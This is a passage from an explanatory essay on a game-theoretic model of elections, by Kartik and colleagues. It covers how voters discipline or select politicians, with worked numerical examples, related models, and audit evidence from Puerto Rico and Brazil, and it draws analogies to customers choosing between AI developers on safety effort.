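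Like the full-effort equilibrium, this construction requires voters to think badly of any incumbent kept when they should have been replaced. Suppose a voter mistakenly keeps an incumbent after a pass and a fail, and the incumbent then passes. Voters expected an opportunist in that position to shirk, and a shirker passes only one time in ten. Bayes' rule would therefore raise the incumbent's reputation from 31 to 80 per cent, and the next voter would want to keep them. An opportunist who foresaw this might work instead of shirking. Kartik and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the reputation drop to zero whatever the result.

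They answer that a permissive definition of equilibrium strengthens their most important conclusion, the guarantee of permanent effort when the incentive condition fails, because it then covers more equilibria. This is correct, but it doesn't defend the bad equilibrium. They also do not show whether shirking can still recur forever under the stricter definition. They do find that it can if voters may bring back former officeholders, or if one long-lived voter replaces the series of short-lived ones and c is small.

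The claim that discipline can fail is thus less secure than the claim that selection succeeds when discipline is impossible.

### When nobody is ever dismissed

An older explanation for lasting bad conduct is that voters replace leaders too rarely. In *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy*, Myerson (2006) describes voters who keep corrupt leaders because any new leader would probably govern corruptly too.

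The logic takes two lines in the notation of the replacement model. If opportunists always shirk, a voter expects

- 0 from keeping a known shirker
- π0 − c from replacing them

so the shirker stays whenever c is greater than π0. Every other incumbent is at least as good as a known shirker, so voters keep them all. Opportunists then have no reason to work, which confirms what voters expected.

Kartik and colleagues assume that c is below π0, which rules this out. Making replacement easier therefore fixes Myerson's trap but not theirs, because voters in their model already replace incumbents readily.

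The model measures c, the cost of replacement, in periods of effort, so c is larger when the person choosing values effort less. Suppose changing AI developer costs a customer 30 dollars. If a period of safety effort is worth 1,000 dollars to the customer, c is 0.03. If most of the harm would fall on other people and the effort is worth only 100 dollars to the customer, c is 0.3, and the customer stays with a developer known to shirk.

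Myerson's remedy is to have provincial governments as well as a national one. A provincial leader who governs responsibly can build a reputation and become a contender for national office, so voters no longer have to choose between a corrupt incumbent and an unknown. Myerson concludes that democracy then cannot keep failing at both levels.

One experiment suggests that a bad equilibrium can exist in theory without people settling into it, at least in a laboratory. *Federal Democracy in the Laboratory* (Bernabel 2016) had subjects play an adapted version of Myerson's game. With a single level of government, they converged on the good outcome, in which leaders acted responsively and won re-election. Under the federal system, subjects replaced corrupt leaders more often, but presidents were less responsive. The experiment did not test the excessive-turnover equilibrium.

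### Voters who already know the politician is corrupt

Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita (2025), in *Corrupt Voting*, are more pessimistic about elections. In their model, voters learn after each election whether the officeholder is honest or corrupt. The officeholder then receives a bribe offer of random size. Only corrupt politicians ever accept, and those who do may be exposed before the next election.

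Voters learn nothing new about how a corrupt politician will behave when he is caught, because they already knew he was corrupt. If replacement is easy, they dismiss every corrupt politician, caught or not, and if it is hard, they keep every one. Since getting caught makes no difference, corrupt politicians take every bribe.

The replacement cost at which voters switch from dismissing to keeping is

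δη0σν/(1 − δλ)

where η0 is the chance that a newcomer is honest, λ is the chance that an honest politician stays honest for another term, ν is the average bribe, and σ is the harm to voters per unit of bribe. Levine and colleagues give an example with δ = 0.95, η0 = 0.2, λ = 0.8, σ = 1 and bribes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The switch then comes at a cost of about 0.40. Above it the outcome resembles Myerson's trap, and below it there is constant turnover with no discipline.

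Elections deter some corruption if voters can commit in advance to dismissing only those who get caught. Levine and colleagues suggest doing this through a constitutional ban on holding office after a corruption conviction. A corrupt politician then refuses small bribes to stay in office for large ones. If the chance of exposure in their example is one in five, their formula implies that the politician refuses bribes below 0.49. These are about half of all offers, but they are the smallest, so the total taken falls by only about a quarter.

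As in the replacement model, better monitoring has a drawback. Levine and colleagues show that more frequent exposure can leave voters worse off under a strict rule, because they have to replace offenders more often and each replacement harms them. Voters who can commit to forgiving some offenders at random avoid this drawback.

Kartik and colleagues get discipline without any commitment, apparently because they allow expectations to depend on the whole record. Voters can then expect a politician to stop working after a failure, which gives them a reason to carry out the dismissal. Levine and colleagues instead assume that a corrupt politician's conduct doesn't depend on past exposure. They also set aside equilibria in which voters randomise, which in their model occur only at one exact replacement cost.

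The shirking equilibrium is also possible because voters are free to keep an incumbent who has failed. A binding rule would remove it. In the made-up example, every newcomer would work from the first period if voters had to dismiss anyone who failed. For AI developers, a comparable rule might be a law that suspends a company's product after a serious accident, even if its customers want to keep using it.

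## How does replacement find good types, and how long does it take?

When the incentive condition fails, voters cannot keep opportunists working, but they can still replace them. Kartik and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that this is enough to produce permanent effort in the end. The proposition has two parts:

- In every equilibrium, every opportunist eventually loses office.
- If the incentive condition fails, every good type has some chance of staying in office forever.

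Each newcomer has the same chance of being a good type who stays forever, so voters who keep trying newcomers are certain to find one eventually.

### Why every opportunist loses office

The proof of the first part begins with an incumbent who never leaves. As in the proof of Proposition 2, the expected value of the incumbent's reputation never changes, and the reputation always stays between 0 and 100 per cent. A quantity with both properties must settle at some value, so the incumbent's reputation must too.

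If it settled at 40 per cent, voters would have stopped learning from results, which can happen only if opportunists work almost as reliably as good types. But opportunists would rather shirk if they could do so for a long time at little risk. For an opportunist with δ = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, working now is worth at most 1.7, even if they could then shirk in office forever. Four periods of shirking in office are worth 1.875. They will therefore work only if constant shirking would bring at least a 9 per cent chance of dismissal during those four periods.

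A politician who works can have the same bad luck as one who shirks, so working doesn't eliminate the risk of losing office. Kartik and colleagues show that this risk never falls below some minimum above zero. An opportunist who keeps facing it will therefore eventually lose office.

The reputation might instead settle at zero, with voters sure that the incumbent is an opportunist. If the incumbent still works occasionally, the same minimum risk applies. If the incumbent has stopped working, voters replace them, because c is below π0. An opportunist's reputation cannot settle at 100 per cent, because voters who update by Bayes' rule do not become certain of something false.

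The argument adapts one by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003). In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, they find that a long-lived player whom nobody can replace cannot keep up a false reputation forever if others see only noisy results. As beliefs settle, each new result changes them less, so a single lapse barely damages the player's reputation. The player therefore lapses now and then, and the lapses add up until they reveal the player's type. If others could see each lapse directly, the first one would destroy the reputation, and fear of this could lead the player to maintain it permanently.

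Exposing an opportunist does little for people who can't replace it. For example, customers might learn that their only supplier is an opportunist and still have to buy from it. Kartik and colleagues note that in the standard model of a firm and its customers without replacement, no equilibrium has eventual full effort, even if the firm might be a good type. Voters benefit from exposing an opportunist because they can then elect someone else.

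### Why some good types stay

Good types have bad luck too, so the second part of the proof has to show that they can build a reputation strong enough to survive it. When the incentive condition fails, newcomers shirk at least some of the time. Voters will therefore keep an incumbent whose reputation is above a certain level, short of certainty, even if an opportunist with the same record would certainly shirk. The proof still has to show that incumbents can reach that level.

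Suppose that no incumbent's reputation could ever rise above 70 per cent. An opportunist with a reputation of 69 per cent would then have to be almost certain to work. If they were going to shirk, a good result would be strong enough evidence of a good type to push their reputation past 70 per cent. With pass-or-fail results and p = 0.6, one pass would raise it to 77 per cent.

But if the opportunist is almost certain to work, results hardly change the reputation. It is still close to 70 per cent in the next period, so the opportunist must again be almost certain to work, and so on. When the incentive condition fails, this cannot continue, because even an opportunist who receives the most favourable treatment must shirk within a fixed number of periods. A good result in that period then takes the reputation above the supposed maximum. The same contradiction rules out any maximum below 100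 per cent. (The proof also needs voters to keep the incumbent after at least one kind of good result, which Kartik and colleagues show separately.)

An incumbent who reaches a high reputation has some chance of never falling low enough to be replaced. Suppose voters keep any incumbent whose reputation is above 20 per cent, and the current one is at 50 per cent. If that reputation were certain to fall to 20 per cent or lower eventually, its expected value when it did would be at most 20 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, however, the expected value must stay at 50 per cent, so some incumbents never fall that far. Those who stay in office permanently are good types, because every opportunist eventually loses office.

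Corollary 1 shows that when the incentive condition fails, the expected payoff of the voter in period t approaches the best possible value as t grows, even after subtracting replacement costs. Kartik and colleagues add that selection would still work if good types sometimes failed to make the effort, although voters would then get only as much effort as good types provide.

### When good types are scarce

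Proposition 4 shows that selection can work even when newcomers are very bad and voters therefore expect little from trying one. If the incentive condition fails and both π0 and c are close to zero, the outside option is close to zero in every equilibrium, and newly installed opportunists almost certainly shirk.

To see why, suppose that newcomers were expected to work most of the time. Voters would then keep an incumbent only if they expected about as much effort from the incumbent as from a newcomer. With so few good types, most of that effort would have to come from opportunists, who would have to keep working as long as voters kept them. But an opportunist must eventually shirk, even under the most favourable treatment. Voters would foresee this and dismiss them, and without the prospect of staying in office, opportunists would have no reason to work before then.

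The proof gives an upper limit on the outside option:

c + [π0 + (1 − π0)η^(T+1)] / [π0 + (1 − π0)η^T]

T is the number of periods within which a favourably treated opportunist must shirk, and the limit is the smallest value the formula gives for any η between 0 and 1. The limit falls slowly as good types become scarcer. If T is 5, one newcomer in a thousand is a good type and c is negligible, the formula implies only that a newcomer's expected effort is below about 0.45. "Almost certainly shirk" therefore describes what happens when good types are extremely rare, and opportunists may work more often when good types are just uncommon.

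Selection still works because voters expect even less effort from an exposed opportunist than from a newcomer. If one newcomer in a hundred is a good type and opportunists always shirk, a newcomer's expected effort is only 0.01. With p = 0.8, the expected effort of an incumbent who fails in their first period is 0.0025, so voters replace them as long as c is below 0.0075. Each voter gains very little, but repeated replacement eventually finds a good type.

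### A worked example

Neither proposition gives the length of the search, but we can calculate it in a made-up case with pass-or-fail results, where p = 0.8, π0 = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3. The incentive condition fails in this case because it requires δ to be at least 0.71.

Opportunists in this case never work. An opportunist's best possible outcome is to hold office forever without working, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. Working raises the chance of a pass by 60 percentage points, so it adds at most 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.43 = 0.26 to an opportunist's expected payoff, less than the 0.5 it subtracts.

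Since opportunists always shirk, a pass is four times as likely from a good type as from an opportunist, and a fail is four times as likely from an opportunist as from a good type. One pass and one fail therefore cancel out, and reputation depends only on the number of passes minus the number of fails. The table also gives reputations for a less accurate case, p = 0.55.

| Passes minus fails | Reputation if p = 0.8 | Reputation if p = 0.55 | What voters do |
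|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 31% | Keep |
| 2 | 80% | 27% | Keep |
| 1 | 50% | 23% | Keep |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | Keep |
| −1 | 6% | 17% | Dismiss |

At p = 0.8, if c is positive but below 0.14, voters dismiss an incumbent as soon as fails outnumber passes. They keep an incumbent with equal numbers of passes and fails, because a newcomer has the same reputation and costs c to install.

Let d be the chance that a good type ever reaches that point. They may fail immediately, with probability 0.2. Otherwise they pass, and their score must then fall by one twice, so

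d = 0.2 + 0.8d²

The solutions are 1 and 0.25, and the correct one is 0.25 because a good type's score tends to rise. Three-quarters of good types therefore stay in office forever. For an opportunist the equation is d = 0.8 + 0.2d², whose solutions are 1 and 4. A probability cannot be 4, so d = 1 and every opportunist eventually loses office, as Proposition 3 requires.

The probability that a newcomer is a good type who will stay forever is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Voters therefore need an average of 1/0.15, or 6.7, officeholders to find one, counting the one who stays. An opportunist's score falls by an average of 0.6 per period, so it takes an average of 1/0.6, or 1.67, periods to fall by one. Good types who lose office last equally long on average. The 5.7 officeholders before the permanent one therefore serve about 9 periods in total, with shirking in nearly all of them.

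Expected effort rises from 0.20 in the first period to 0.30 in the second and 0.47 in the fifth. Voters are never certain that they have found a good type. Even after three passes in a row, there is a 6 per cent chance that the incumbent is an opportunist who has been lucky.

### Less informative results

Now suppose that p is 0.55 and c is below 0.03, with everything else unchanged. Voters follow the same rule, but good types pass only slightly more often than opportunists. The chance that a good type eventually loses office rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent. Voters need an average of 27.5 officeholders to find one who stays permanently. Those who leave serve about 10 periods each, so the permanent one arrives after about 265 periods.

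The general formula for the average wait in this kind of case is

[p/(π0(2p − 1)) − 1]/(2p − 1)

It applies when opportunists always shirk and c is small enough that voters dismiss anyone with more fails than passes. π0 is 0.2 throughout the table.

| Accuracy of results, p | Officeholders needed | Periods before the permanent one arrives | Periods of shirking among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
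| 0.80 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.55 | 27.5 | 265 | 220 |
| 0.51 | 127.5 | 6,325 | 5,100 |

When p is close to one half, halving the gap between good types' and opportunists' pass rates roughly quadruples the wait. Voters keep each opportunist twice as long and dismiss more good types by mistake.

More tolerant voters would not finish the search sooner. If c were 0.04 at p = 0.55, voters would replace an officeholder only once fails outnumbered passes by two. More good types would survive early bad luck, so voters would need only about 15 officeholders. But opportunists would stay twice as long, and the average wait would rise to about 280 periods.

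The search also takes longer when good types are scarce. At p = 0.8, lowering π0 from one in five to one in a hundred raises the average wait from 9 periods to about 220.

To apply these figures to AI developers, we have to choose the length of a period. If a period is the time between major releases, and a developer has two a year, 9 periods last less than five years and 265 last more than 130 years. The average search at p = 0.55 also goes through more than twice as many candidates as there were companies that published or updated risk plans in 2025 (twelve).

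Searches for good workers are sometimes much quicker. Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, find that schools can identify better teachers only after seeing some of their work. They recommend observing the first few years of teaching and keeping only the highest performers. A school district can observe many new teachers at once, while voters in the replacement model try one politician at a time. Customers can also compare several AI developers at once, which could shorten the search, but several careless developers could then cause harm at the same time.

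### A guarantee without a date

The promise of eventual full effort is like what computer scientists call a liveness property, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes as a requirement that something good eventually happens while a program runs, such as the program finishing its task. No finite record can prove that the requirement has failed, because a program that hasn't finished might still finish later. Similarly, a thousand periods of shirking would be consistent with Theorem 1. They would be strong evidence against particular values of p and π0, but the theorem covers every combination for which the incentive condition fails.

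Kartik and colleagues mention the time it takes to find a permanent good type, but they don't put a limit on it. A promise to reach permanent effort within ten periods would be different, because people could check it after ten periods.

An event can be certain to happen and still have an infinite average waiting time. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) models people who choose one after another between two options, one of which is better. Each person has some private evidence and sees what everyone before them chose. People are certain to stop making mistakes eventually, but if the private evidence follows a bell curve, the expected time until the last mistake is infinite. Strong evidence is then so rare that people usually copy those before them, and a wrong choice can persist for a very long time. If strong evidence is common enough,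 the expected time is finite.

One advantage of the replacement model is that every newcomer has the same chance of becoming permanent, so the average number of officeholders needed to find a permanent one is always finite, though it can be arbitrarily large.

Voters in the replacement model also see the incumbent's results, whereas customers of an AI developer may know little more than which product other people use. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues find that people learn much more slowly from others' choices than from others' private evidence. If people could see all their predecessors' private evidence, twice as many predecessors would provide about twice as much evidence. If they see only choices, and the private evidence follows a bell curve, the strength of the evidence eventually grows in proportion to √(log t), where t is the number of predecessors. At that rate, it would take 100 million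 predecessors to provide twice as much evidence as 100 do.

The wait matters because people suffer harm during it. The made-up developers from earlier have an accident in 0.05 per cent of periods if they are careful and 0.2 per cent if they shirk. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and safety effort uses up a tenth of the benefit of the position. Effort then gains an opportunist at most 0.0135 of that benefit and uses up 0.1, so opportunists always shirk. Every period without an accident improves a developer's reputation, so customers never leave an opportunist before its first accident.

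If one newcomer in five is a good type, customers will go through an average of four opportunists before they meet a good type. Each of the four must have at least one accident before it loses its customers. The search therefore involves at least four accidents on average and takes at least 2,000 periods, during which a careful developer would have had about one accident. If accidents were rarer for everyone, the search would take longer but would still involve at least four on average. The theorem doesn't limit how much harm each accident does. Four unusable bookings might be acceptable for the sake of finding a conscientious developer, but if the accidents are disasters, the first one could do more harm than all the later good conduct prevents.

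## Which assumptions carry the result?

Kartik and colleagues also relax the main assumptions of their model one at a time.

| Change to the model | If the incentive condition holds | If the incentive condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| No good types | Full effort is possible, but so is permanent shirking | No equilibrium has eventual full effort |
| Some politicians always shirk | Full effort is possible only under a stricter condition | Every equilibrium has eventual full effort |
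| Incumbents sometimes leave for other reasons | Full effort is possible | No equilibrium has eventual full effort |
| Voters can bring back former incumbents | Full effort is possible but not certain | Unknown |
| One patient voter replaces the short-lived ones | Full effort is possible but not certain if c is small | Unknown |

The left-hand results barely change. The guarantee of permanent effort, which belongs in the right-hand column, is more fragile.

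### Good types and bad types

The guarantee fails if there are no good types, because voters then have none to find. Even a tiny share of good types restores it if the replacement cost is low enough, but voters may then need thousands of periods to find one.

Bad types shirk even when they are certain to lose their position for it. A developer that thinks the risks of AI are imaginary might behave this way. Voters eventually identify bad types from their results and remove them, as they do opportunists. In the worked example, opportunists never work, so replacing half of them with bad types would change nothing.

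Bad types make discipline harder. Voters sometimes need to forgive mildly disappointing results, since a politician who expects to lose office over every small misfortune has little to protect. But if bad types exist, a long run of such results will convince voters that the incumbent is one, and they will vote the incumbent out. An opportunist who expects this has less reason to work.

### Incumbents who leave anyway

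An incumbent may leave office regardless of what voters want, as when a politician retires or a larger company buys a smaller one. Suppose this happens with probability 1 − ρ each period. A benefit one period away is then worth only δρ times as much as the same benefit now, because the incumbent has to wait for it and might not be there to receive it. Kartik and colleagues show that the incentive condition stays the same, except that the effective discount factor δρ replaces δ.

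In the earlier accident example, the threat of losing customers could keep an opportunistic developer careful if δ was at least 0.885. A developer with δ = 0.95 meets that threshold. But if it also has a one-in-ten chance each year of leaving the market for other reasons, δρ is 0.855, which is too low for the threat to keep it careful.

Exits also undo selection, because every good type eventually leaves and voters have to start searching again. But if exits are rare, a good type stays much longer than the search takes. Kartik and colleagues prove that as ρ approaches 1, with δρ held fixed, long-run average effort approaches its maximum in every equilibrium.

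Exits must be rare for the result to hold, and how rare depends on how fast voters learn. The table extends the worked example, in which one newcomer in five is a good type and opportunists never work. In the table, voters dismiss anyone with more fails than passes.

| Chance of leaving each period | Average time until an outside exit | Periods with effort if p = 0.8 | Periods with effort if p = 0.55 |
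|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 periods | 57% | 26% |
| 1% | 100 periods | 92% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 periods | 99% | 83% |

Voters who picked politicians at random would get effort in 20 per cent of periods. With p = 0.55 and a 10 per cent chance of exit each period, watching and replacing politicians raises this only to 26 per cent. That exit rate means one exit every 10 periods on average, or every five years for AI developers with two major releases a year. Selection would therefore add very little safety effort in an industry with frequent takeovers and poor information about safety.

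### A short list of candidates

Kartik and colleagues suspect that their guarantee might survive if voters could bring back former incumbents, but they have no proof. The difficulty is that the alternative to the incumbent would then vary. It might be an unknown newcomer or a former incumbent with a mixed record, and its value would change as records build up.

The paper leaves the case of a finite pool of politicians to other work, noting that the pool would have to contain at least one good type. If each developer independently had a one-in-five chance of being a good type, the chance that none of them was would be 7 per cent with twelve developers and 51 per cent with three.

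Even a pool with a good type may not be enough. For example, suppose a market has three firms, with p = 0.8, π0 = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, so opportunists never work. Customers try one firm at a time, can return to a firm they left, and face a switching cost of 0.1.

Customers leave the first firm if its fails ever outnumber its passes, because its reputation is then 6 per cent and an untried firm offers 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. They treat the second firm the same way, but if they reach the third, they never leave it. Going back to a firm with a reputation of 6 per cent would bring expected effort of only 0.06, less than the 0.1 they lose by switching, so they would rather stay with a firm they know is shirking.

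Each of the first two firms has a 15 per cent chance of being a good type that keeps its customers, and the third has a 20 per cent chance of being a good type. The chance of permanent effort is therefore

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85² × 0.20 = 0.42

With an endless supply of newcomers, customers would end up with a good type with probability 1. If there are only three firms, exactly one of them is a good type, and customers try them in random order, they end up with a shirking firm one time in six. Free switching would solve this, because customers would keep returning to the firm with the best record and would eventually stay with the good type.

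### Voters who look ahead

A step in the proof of selection fails when voters are patient, even though patience would let them accept a bad period now for the sake of good ones later. If a voter who cares only about the current period keeps an incumbent who will shirk unless they are a good type, that voter will also keep anyone with a better reputation. A patient voter might not, because the incumbent with the better reputation could be likely to behave worse later. Reputations might then stop short of the level at which good types are safe, and Kartik and colleagues cannot say whether any equilibrium leads to permanent effort.

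Papers that start from patient voters reach very different outcomes. *Making Elections Work* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) finds conditions under which voters can get as close as they like to their "first best" in an equilibrium. The first best is what voters would get if they could see politicians' actions and characteristics perfectly and could commit in advance to richer contracts, including monetary rewards and punishments (University of Luxembourg, *Making Elections Work with Prof. Vincent Anesi*, 2021).

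Politicians' types change over time in this model, so finding a good one once is not enough. Anesi and Buisseret's proofs use a game divided into long blocks. If a candidate's record over a block differs too much from what proper conduct would produce, the candidate becomes ineligible for a fixed number of blocks and can then return. Luck mostly averages out over a long block, so a candidate who behaves well is rarely suspended by mistake.

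The result depends on voters acting together on a complicated plan, as well as on almost perfect patience. Thousands of separate customers could hardly suspend an AI developer for a fixed term and then readmit it, but a licensing authority could.

*Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) finds that patient voters may deliberately let an incumbent become lazy. Its main model has no good types. Each period, the officeholder privately learns whether conditions are good or bad. Effort produces results only in good conditions, so voters cannot tell whether a failure was caused by bad conditions or idleness.

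If effort is cheap enough and politicians are patient enough, voters can get everything they want by treating every term alike. Otherwise, the best equilibrium for voters makes the job more secure after each success:

- A politician who fails in their first term loses office.
- After some successes, a politician may survive a failure, but with less security than before.
- After enough successes in a row, voters re-elect the politician forever, and the politician never works again.

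Politicians work hardest early in their careers, motivated by the prospect of an easy future. This is the same growing promise described in the earlier discussion of what happens when the incentive condition fails, but here voters eventually keep it. In the replacement model they would not, because a voter who cares only about today prefers a newcomer to a known shirker.

Acharya and colleagues accept that this equilibrium gives voters a great deal of power to keep promises, so they study voters who would abandon a bad arrangement if a reliably better one were available. A politician's job security still rises with success but never becomes complete. Acharya and colleagues also add bad types who always fail. Voters then replace politicians until one succeeds. Success proves that the politician is able, but an able politician is still an opportunist whose effort can decline. If able politicians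 are rare, firing one means a long wait for the next, so voters lose more by providing strong incentives.

Under permanent selection, an AI developer's long clean record suggests that customers have found a good type. In the equilibrium that Acharya and colleagues describe, the same record could instead mean that the developer has earned enough trust to stop trying.

### When nobody can replace the incumbent

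Cripps and colleagues show that reputation can be valuable for a while even without replacement. In their example, a long-lived player, such as a firm, chooses high or low effort, and a series of short-lived partners choose whether to rely on it. When they rely on it, the firm gets 2 per period for high effort and 3 for low effort. It gets 1 for low effort when they don't.

If there are no good types and results match effort nine times in ten, a patient firm can average a payoff of at most 1.875. Cripps and colleagues cite an earlier result of Fudenberg and Levine that if there is a small chance the firm is a good type, a patient enough opportunist can expect nearly 2 in every equilibrium. But the opportunist gains this advantage early, because its lapses eventually reveal its type. Play then returns to what could have happened without good types. Even then, a firm in the example with δ above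 0.625 might still work half the time, because its partners respond to the latest result.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something to renew people's uncertainty. One possibility is that types change, as in three papers that Kartik and colleagues list: Phelan (2006), Wiseman (2008), and Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (2012).

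Suppose that a good type has a 5 per cent chance each period of becoming an opportunist. No firm can then start a period with a reputation above 95 per cent, however good its record. If p = 0.8 and opportunists shirk, one bad result lowers a reputation from 95 to 83 per cent. If types were fixed and the reputation had reached 99.9 per cent, the same result would lower it only to 99.6 per cent. A firm therefore has more to lose from a failure when its customers can never be certain of its type.

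Selection would be weaker in the replacement model if politicians' types could change. A good type who becomes an opportunist is like one who leaves office, except that voters find out only when results get worse. If a developer's motives could change with its leadership, customers could be relying on a reputation that previous leaders earned.

Limited records can also preserve uncertainty. Kartik and colleagues cite Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) for models in which people remember only part of a player's history. If customers see only a firm's last three results, a firm with a century of success still has to keep earning its reputation. Kartik and colleagues also mention a model by Pei (2024) with short memories, in which it is possible to get close to full effort in every equilibrium. The disadvantage is that customers also forget failures, which matters if a failure was a rare accident that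 provided most of the available evidence.

### Rivals who stay in the market

The third way to sustain a reputation is competition between long-lived firms. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) starts from a monopoly whose customers have become convinced that it is competent. They put a bad result down to luck, so the firm loses almost nothing by slacking. When there are rivals, customers also compare the firm with the alternatives, and a small loss of reputation can be enough to make them leave.

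The firms that Hörner calls good are opportunists in the sense used here, because they work only when it is profitable. They compete with bad firms, which never work, and no firm works unconditionally. Customers see prices and whether a firm has existing customers, but they see results only from the firm they use.

Hörner studies equilibria in which all opportunists work and firms of the same age charge the same price. Customers then leave after a single bad result, because they can switch to a firm with a perfect record at the same price. Careful firms lose their customers through bad luck, as in the full-effort equilibrium of the replacement model.

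Firms put up with this risk because a long record of success lets them charge more. In the simpler version of the model, the price eventually exceeds the cost of effort by

cost of effort × interest rate × α/(α − β)

where α is the chance of a good result with effort and β is the chance without it. If α is 0.9, β is 0.6 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the premium is 15 per cent of the cost of effort. With the rare accidents used earlier, α is 0.995 and β is 0.98, and the premium is 3.3 times the cost of effort. If accidents were ten times rarer, it would be 33 times the cost.

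Customers have to be willing to pay this premium. In the rare-accident case, effort prevents 1.5 accidents per hundred periods. If it were sold at cost, it would be worth buying when an accident cost the customer at least about 67 times as much as a period of effort. With the premium, an accident has to cost the customer at least about 290 times as much. Harm to third parties counts only if customers care about it.

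The simpler version also fails if switching is costly. A customer who is 99.9 per cent sure of a firm may still be 99.6 per cent sure after a failure, so even a small cost of switching can make them stay. If customers stay after failures, an opportunist has no reason to work. Hörner also describes equilibria in which a firm that has failed keeps some customers by cutting its price. Effort is harder to sustain in these equilibria, because a failing firm loses less and its successful rivals gain fewer customers.

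### The closest match to a few well-known firms

Of these settings, competition between lasting rivals looks most like the market for advanced AI. A customer who leaves a well-known developer usually goes to another with its own record and price, rather than to an unknown one. The first developer may keep its other customers and can win back the one who left. As Kartik and colleagues point out, the value of leaving therefore changes with the rivals' histories in competitive models, including that of Deb and Fanning (2025), whereas leaving always means starting afresh in the model by Kartik and colleagues.

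Hörner's version differs from the AI industry in assuming that there are very many small firms and that a customer who leaves a firm cannot recognise it afterwards. Hörner argues that the number of firms is not essential, because even a firm with an excellent reputation has to fear younger, cheaper ones. But customers would still recognise a famous developer after leaving it, so it could not lose them all and then pass for a new company.

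Ongoing work by Ali (2025), as Kartik and colleagues describe it, comes closer in that respect. It has only two politicians, and voters can switch back and forth between them. Ali finds conditions under which every equilibrium in a certain class has eventual full effort and some have full effort from the start. These two results never hold together in the replacement model. They differ partly because Ali considers only politicians who don't randomise, which also rules out the recurring shirking that Kartik and colleagues construct.

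In both Hörner's and Ali's models, effort lasts because firms or politicians keep responding to the threat of being replaced, not because customers or voters eventually select one who would make the effort without that threat. If a few well-known AI developers respond the same way, their safety effort depends on whether customers would really leave after a failure. If customers wouldn't leave, selection may not guarantee the effort either.

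## What do real elections and audits show?

Researchers can't see whether a politician is a good type, so they compare politicians who face different incentives or amounts of scrutiny. Much of the best evidence comes from corruption audits, because auditors can count things that voters couldn't see at the time. Like poor safety work, corruption benefits someone at the expense of people who see only the results, though the two differ in other ways.

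### Audits before and after elections

Puerto Rico's Office of the Comptroller has audited the island's municipalities since the 1950s, in an order set at the start. Whether a report comes out before or after an election therefore doesn't depend on the mayor's behavior. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) used this difference in timing to study whether audits reduce corruption permanently.

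In the study's early results, corruption was about two-thirds lower where the audit report came out before the election, with an average of 0.8 corrupt violations per report, compared with 2.2 where it came out afterwards. Mayors can anticipate the audits, so those who expect voters to hear the findings before voting have a reason to avoid corruption.

By the next round of audits, most of the difference had disappeared. The averages were 1.3 and 1.6, a gap that could be due to chance. Yet mayors in the municipalities with timely audits were more likely to win re-election. Where the first audit found no corruption, the mayor serving the next term won re-election 44 per cent of the time if the report had come out before the earlier election, and 20 per cent if it had come out after.

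Bobonis and colleagues explain this with a model that has opportunists and bad types but no good types. Audits help voters remove the bad types, who are corrupt whatever happens. They call the mayors who survive "responsive but corruptible". Once voters know that a mayor is responsive, the mayor only has to do as well as an untried replacement, who might be a bad type. Suppose half of newcomers are bad types who never work, and the other half work 80 per cent of the time. Voters then expect a newcomer to work 40 per cent of the time on average, so a mayor with a proven record can cut their effort from 80 to 40 per cent without losing to one.

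These results support discipline and a limited kind of selection. In the replacement model, a good record can be evidence that someone will work even when nobody can punish them. In Puerto Rico, a good record seems to have been evidence only that a mayor would behave when an audit was about to reach voters. Mayors may simply have timed their corruption around the audits, but that wouldn't explain why they later won more elections.

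### Six decades without a lasting improvement

Puerto Rican mayors have no term limits, so the island is one of the better places to look for permanent selection. *Development and Decay* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and colleagues, 2021) examines all the municipal audit reports from 1952 to 2015. Corruption was moderately high at first, fell from the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, and then rose gradually until the end of the century. It fell again in the early 2000s, during a government anti-corruption campaign, and then slowly rose again.

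This doesn't refute the guarantee of eventual full effort. The period covers only about 16 terms, and in the earlier made-up examples the average search took from 4 periods to more than 6,000. Mayors also retire and die, so voters would have to start searching again even after finding a good type. No study of real elections can show whether voters eventually remove every opportunist and keep a good type forever.

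The record raises doubts about the model's assumption that voters choose whoever they expect to work harder. Many Puerto Rican voters stay loyal to one party because of its position on whether the island should become a US state. Timely audits reduced corruption mainly in municipalities where the parties had alternated in power. From the 1990s, corruption also tended to be lower in places with more competition and turnover. That looks more like Myerson's trap, in which voters keep bad incumbents, than the trap of excessive turnover. However, none of these studies specifically examines whether voters dismissed mayors with good reputations.

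### Voters or judges?

Brazilian mayors face a two-term limit, so only those in their first term can seek re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2010) used audit reports to compare the two groups and found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. Selection alone should make second-term mayors less corrupt, because voters have already chosen to re-elect them. The difference is therefore fairly good evidence that the prospect of re-election disciplines mayors, although second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to misappropriate resources.

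The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, as expected if courts can partly substitute for elections. It was also larger where people had less access to information. The second finding fits poorly with the replacement model, in which discipline is easier when voters learn more from results. One possible reason is that information also reaches prosecutors, and so restrains mayors who cannot run for re-election.

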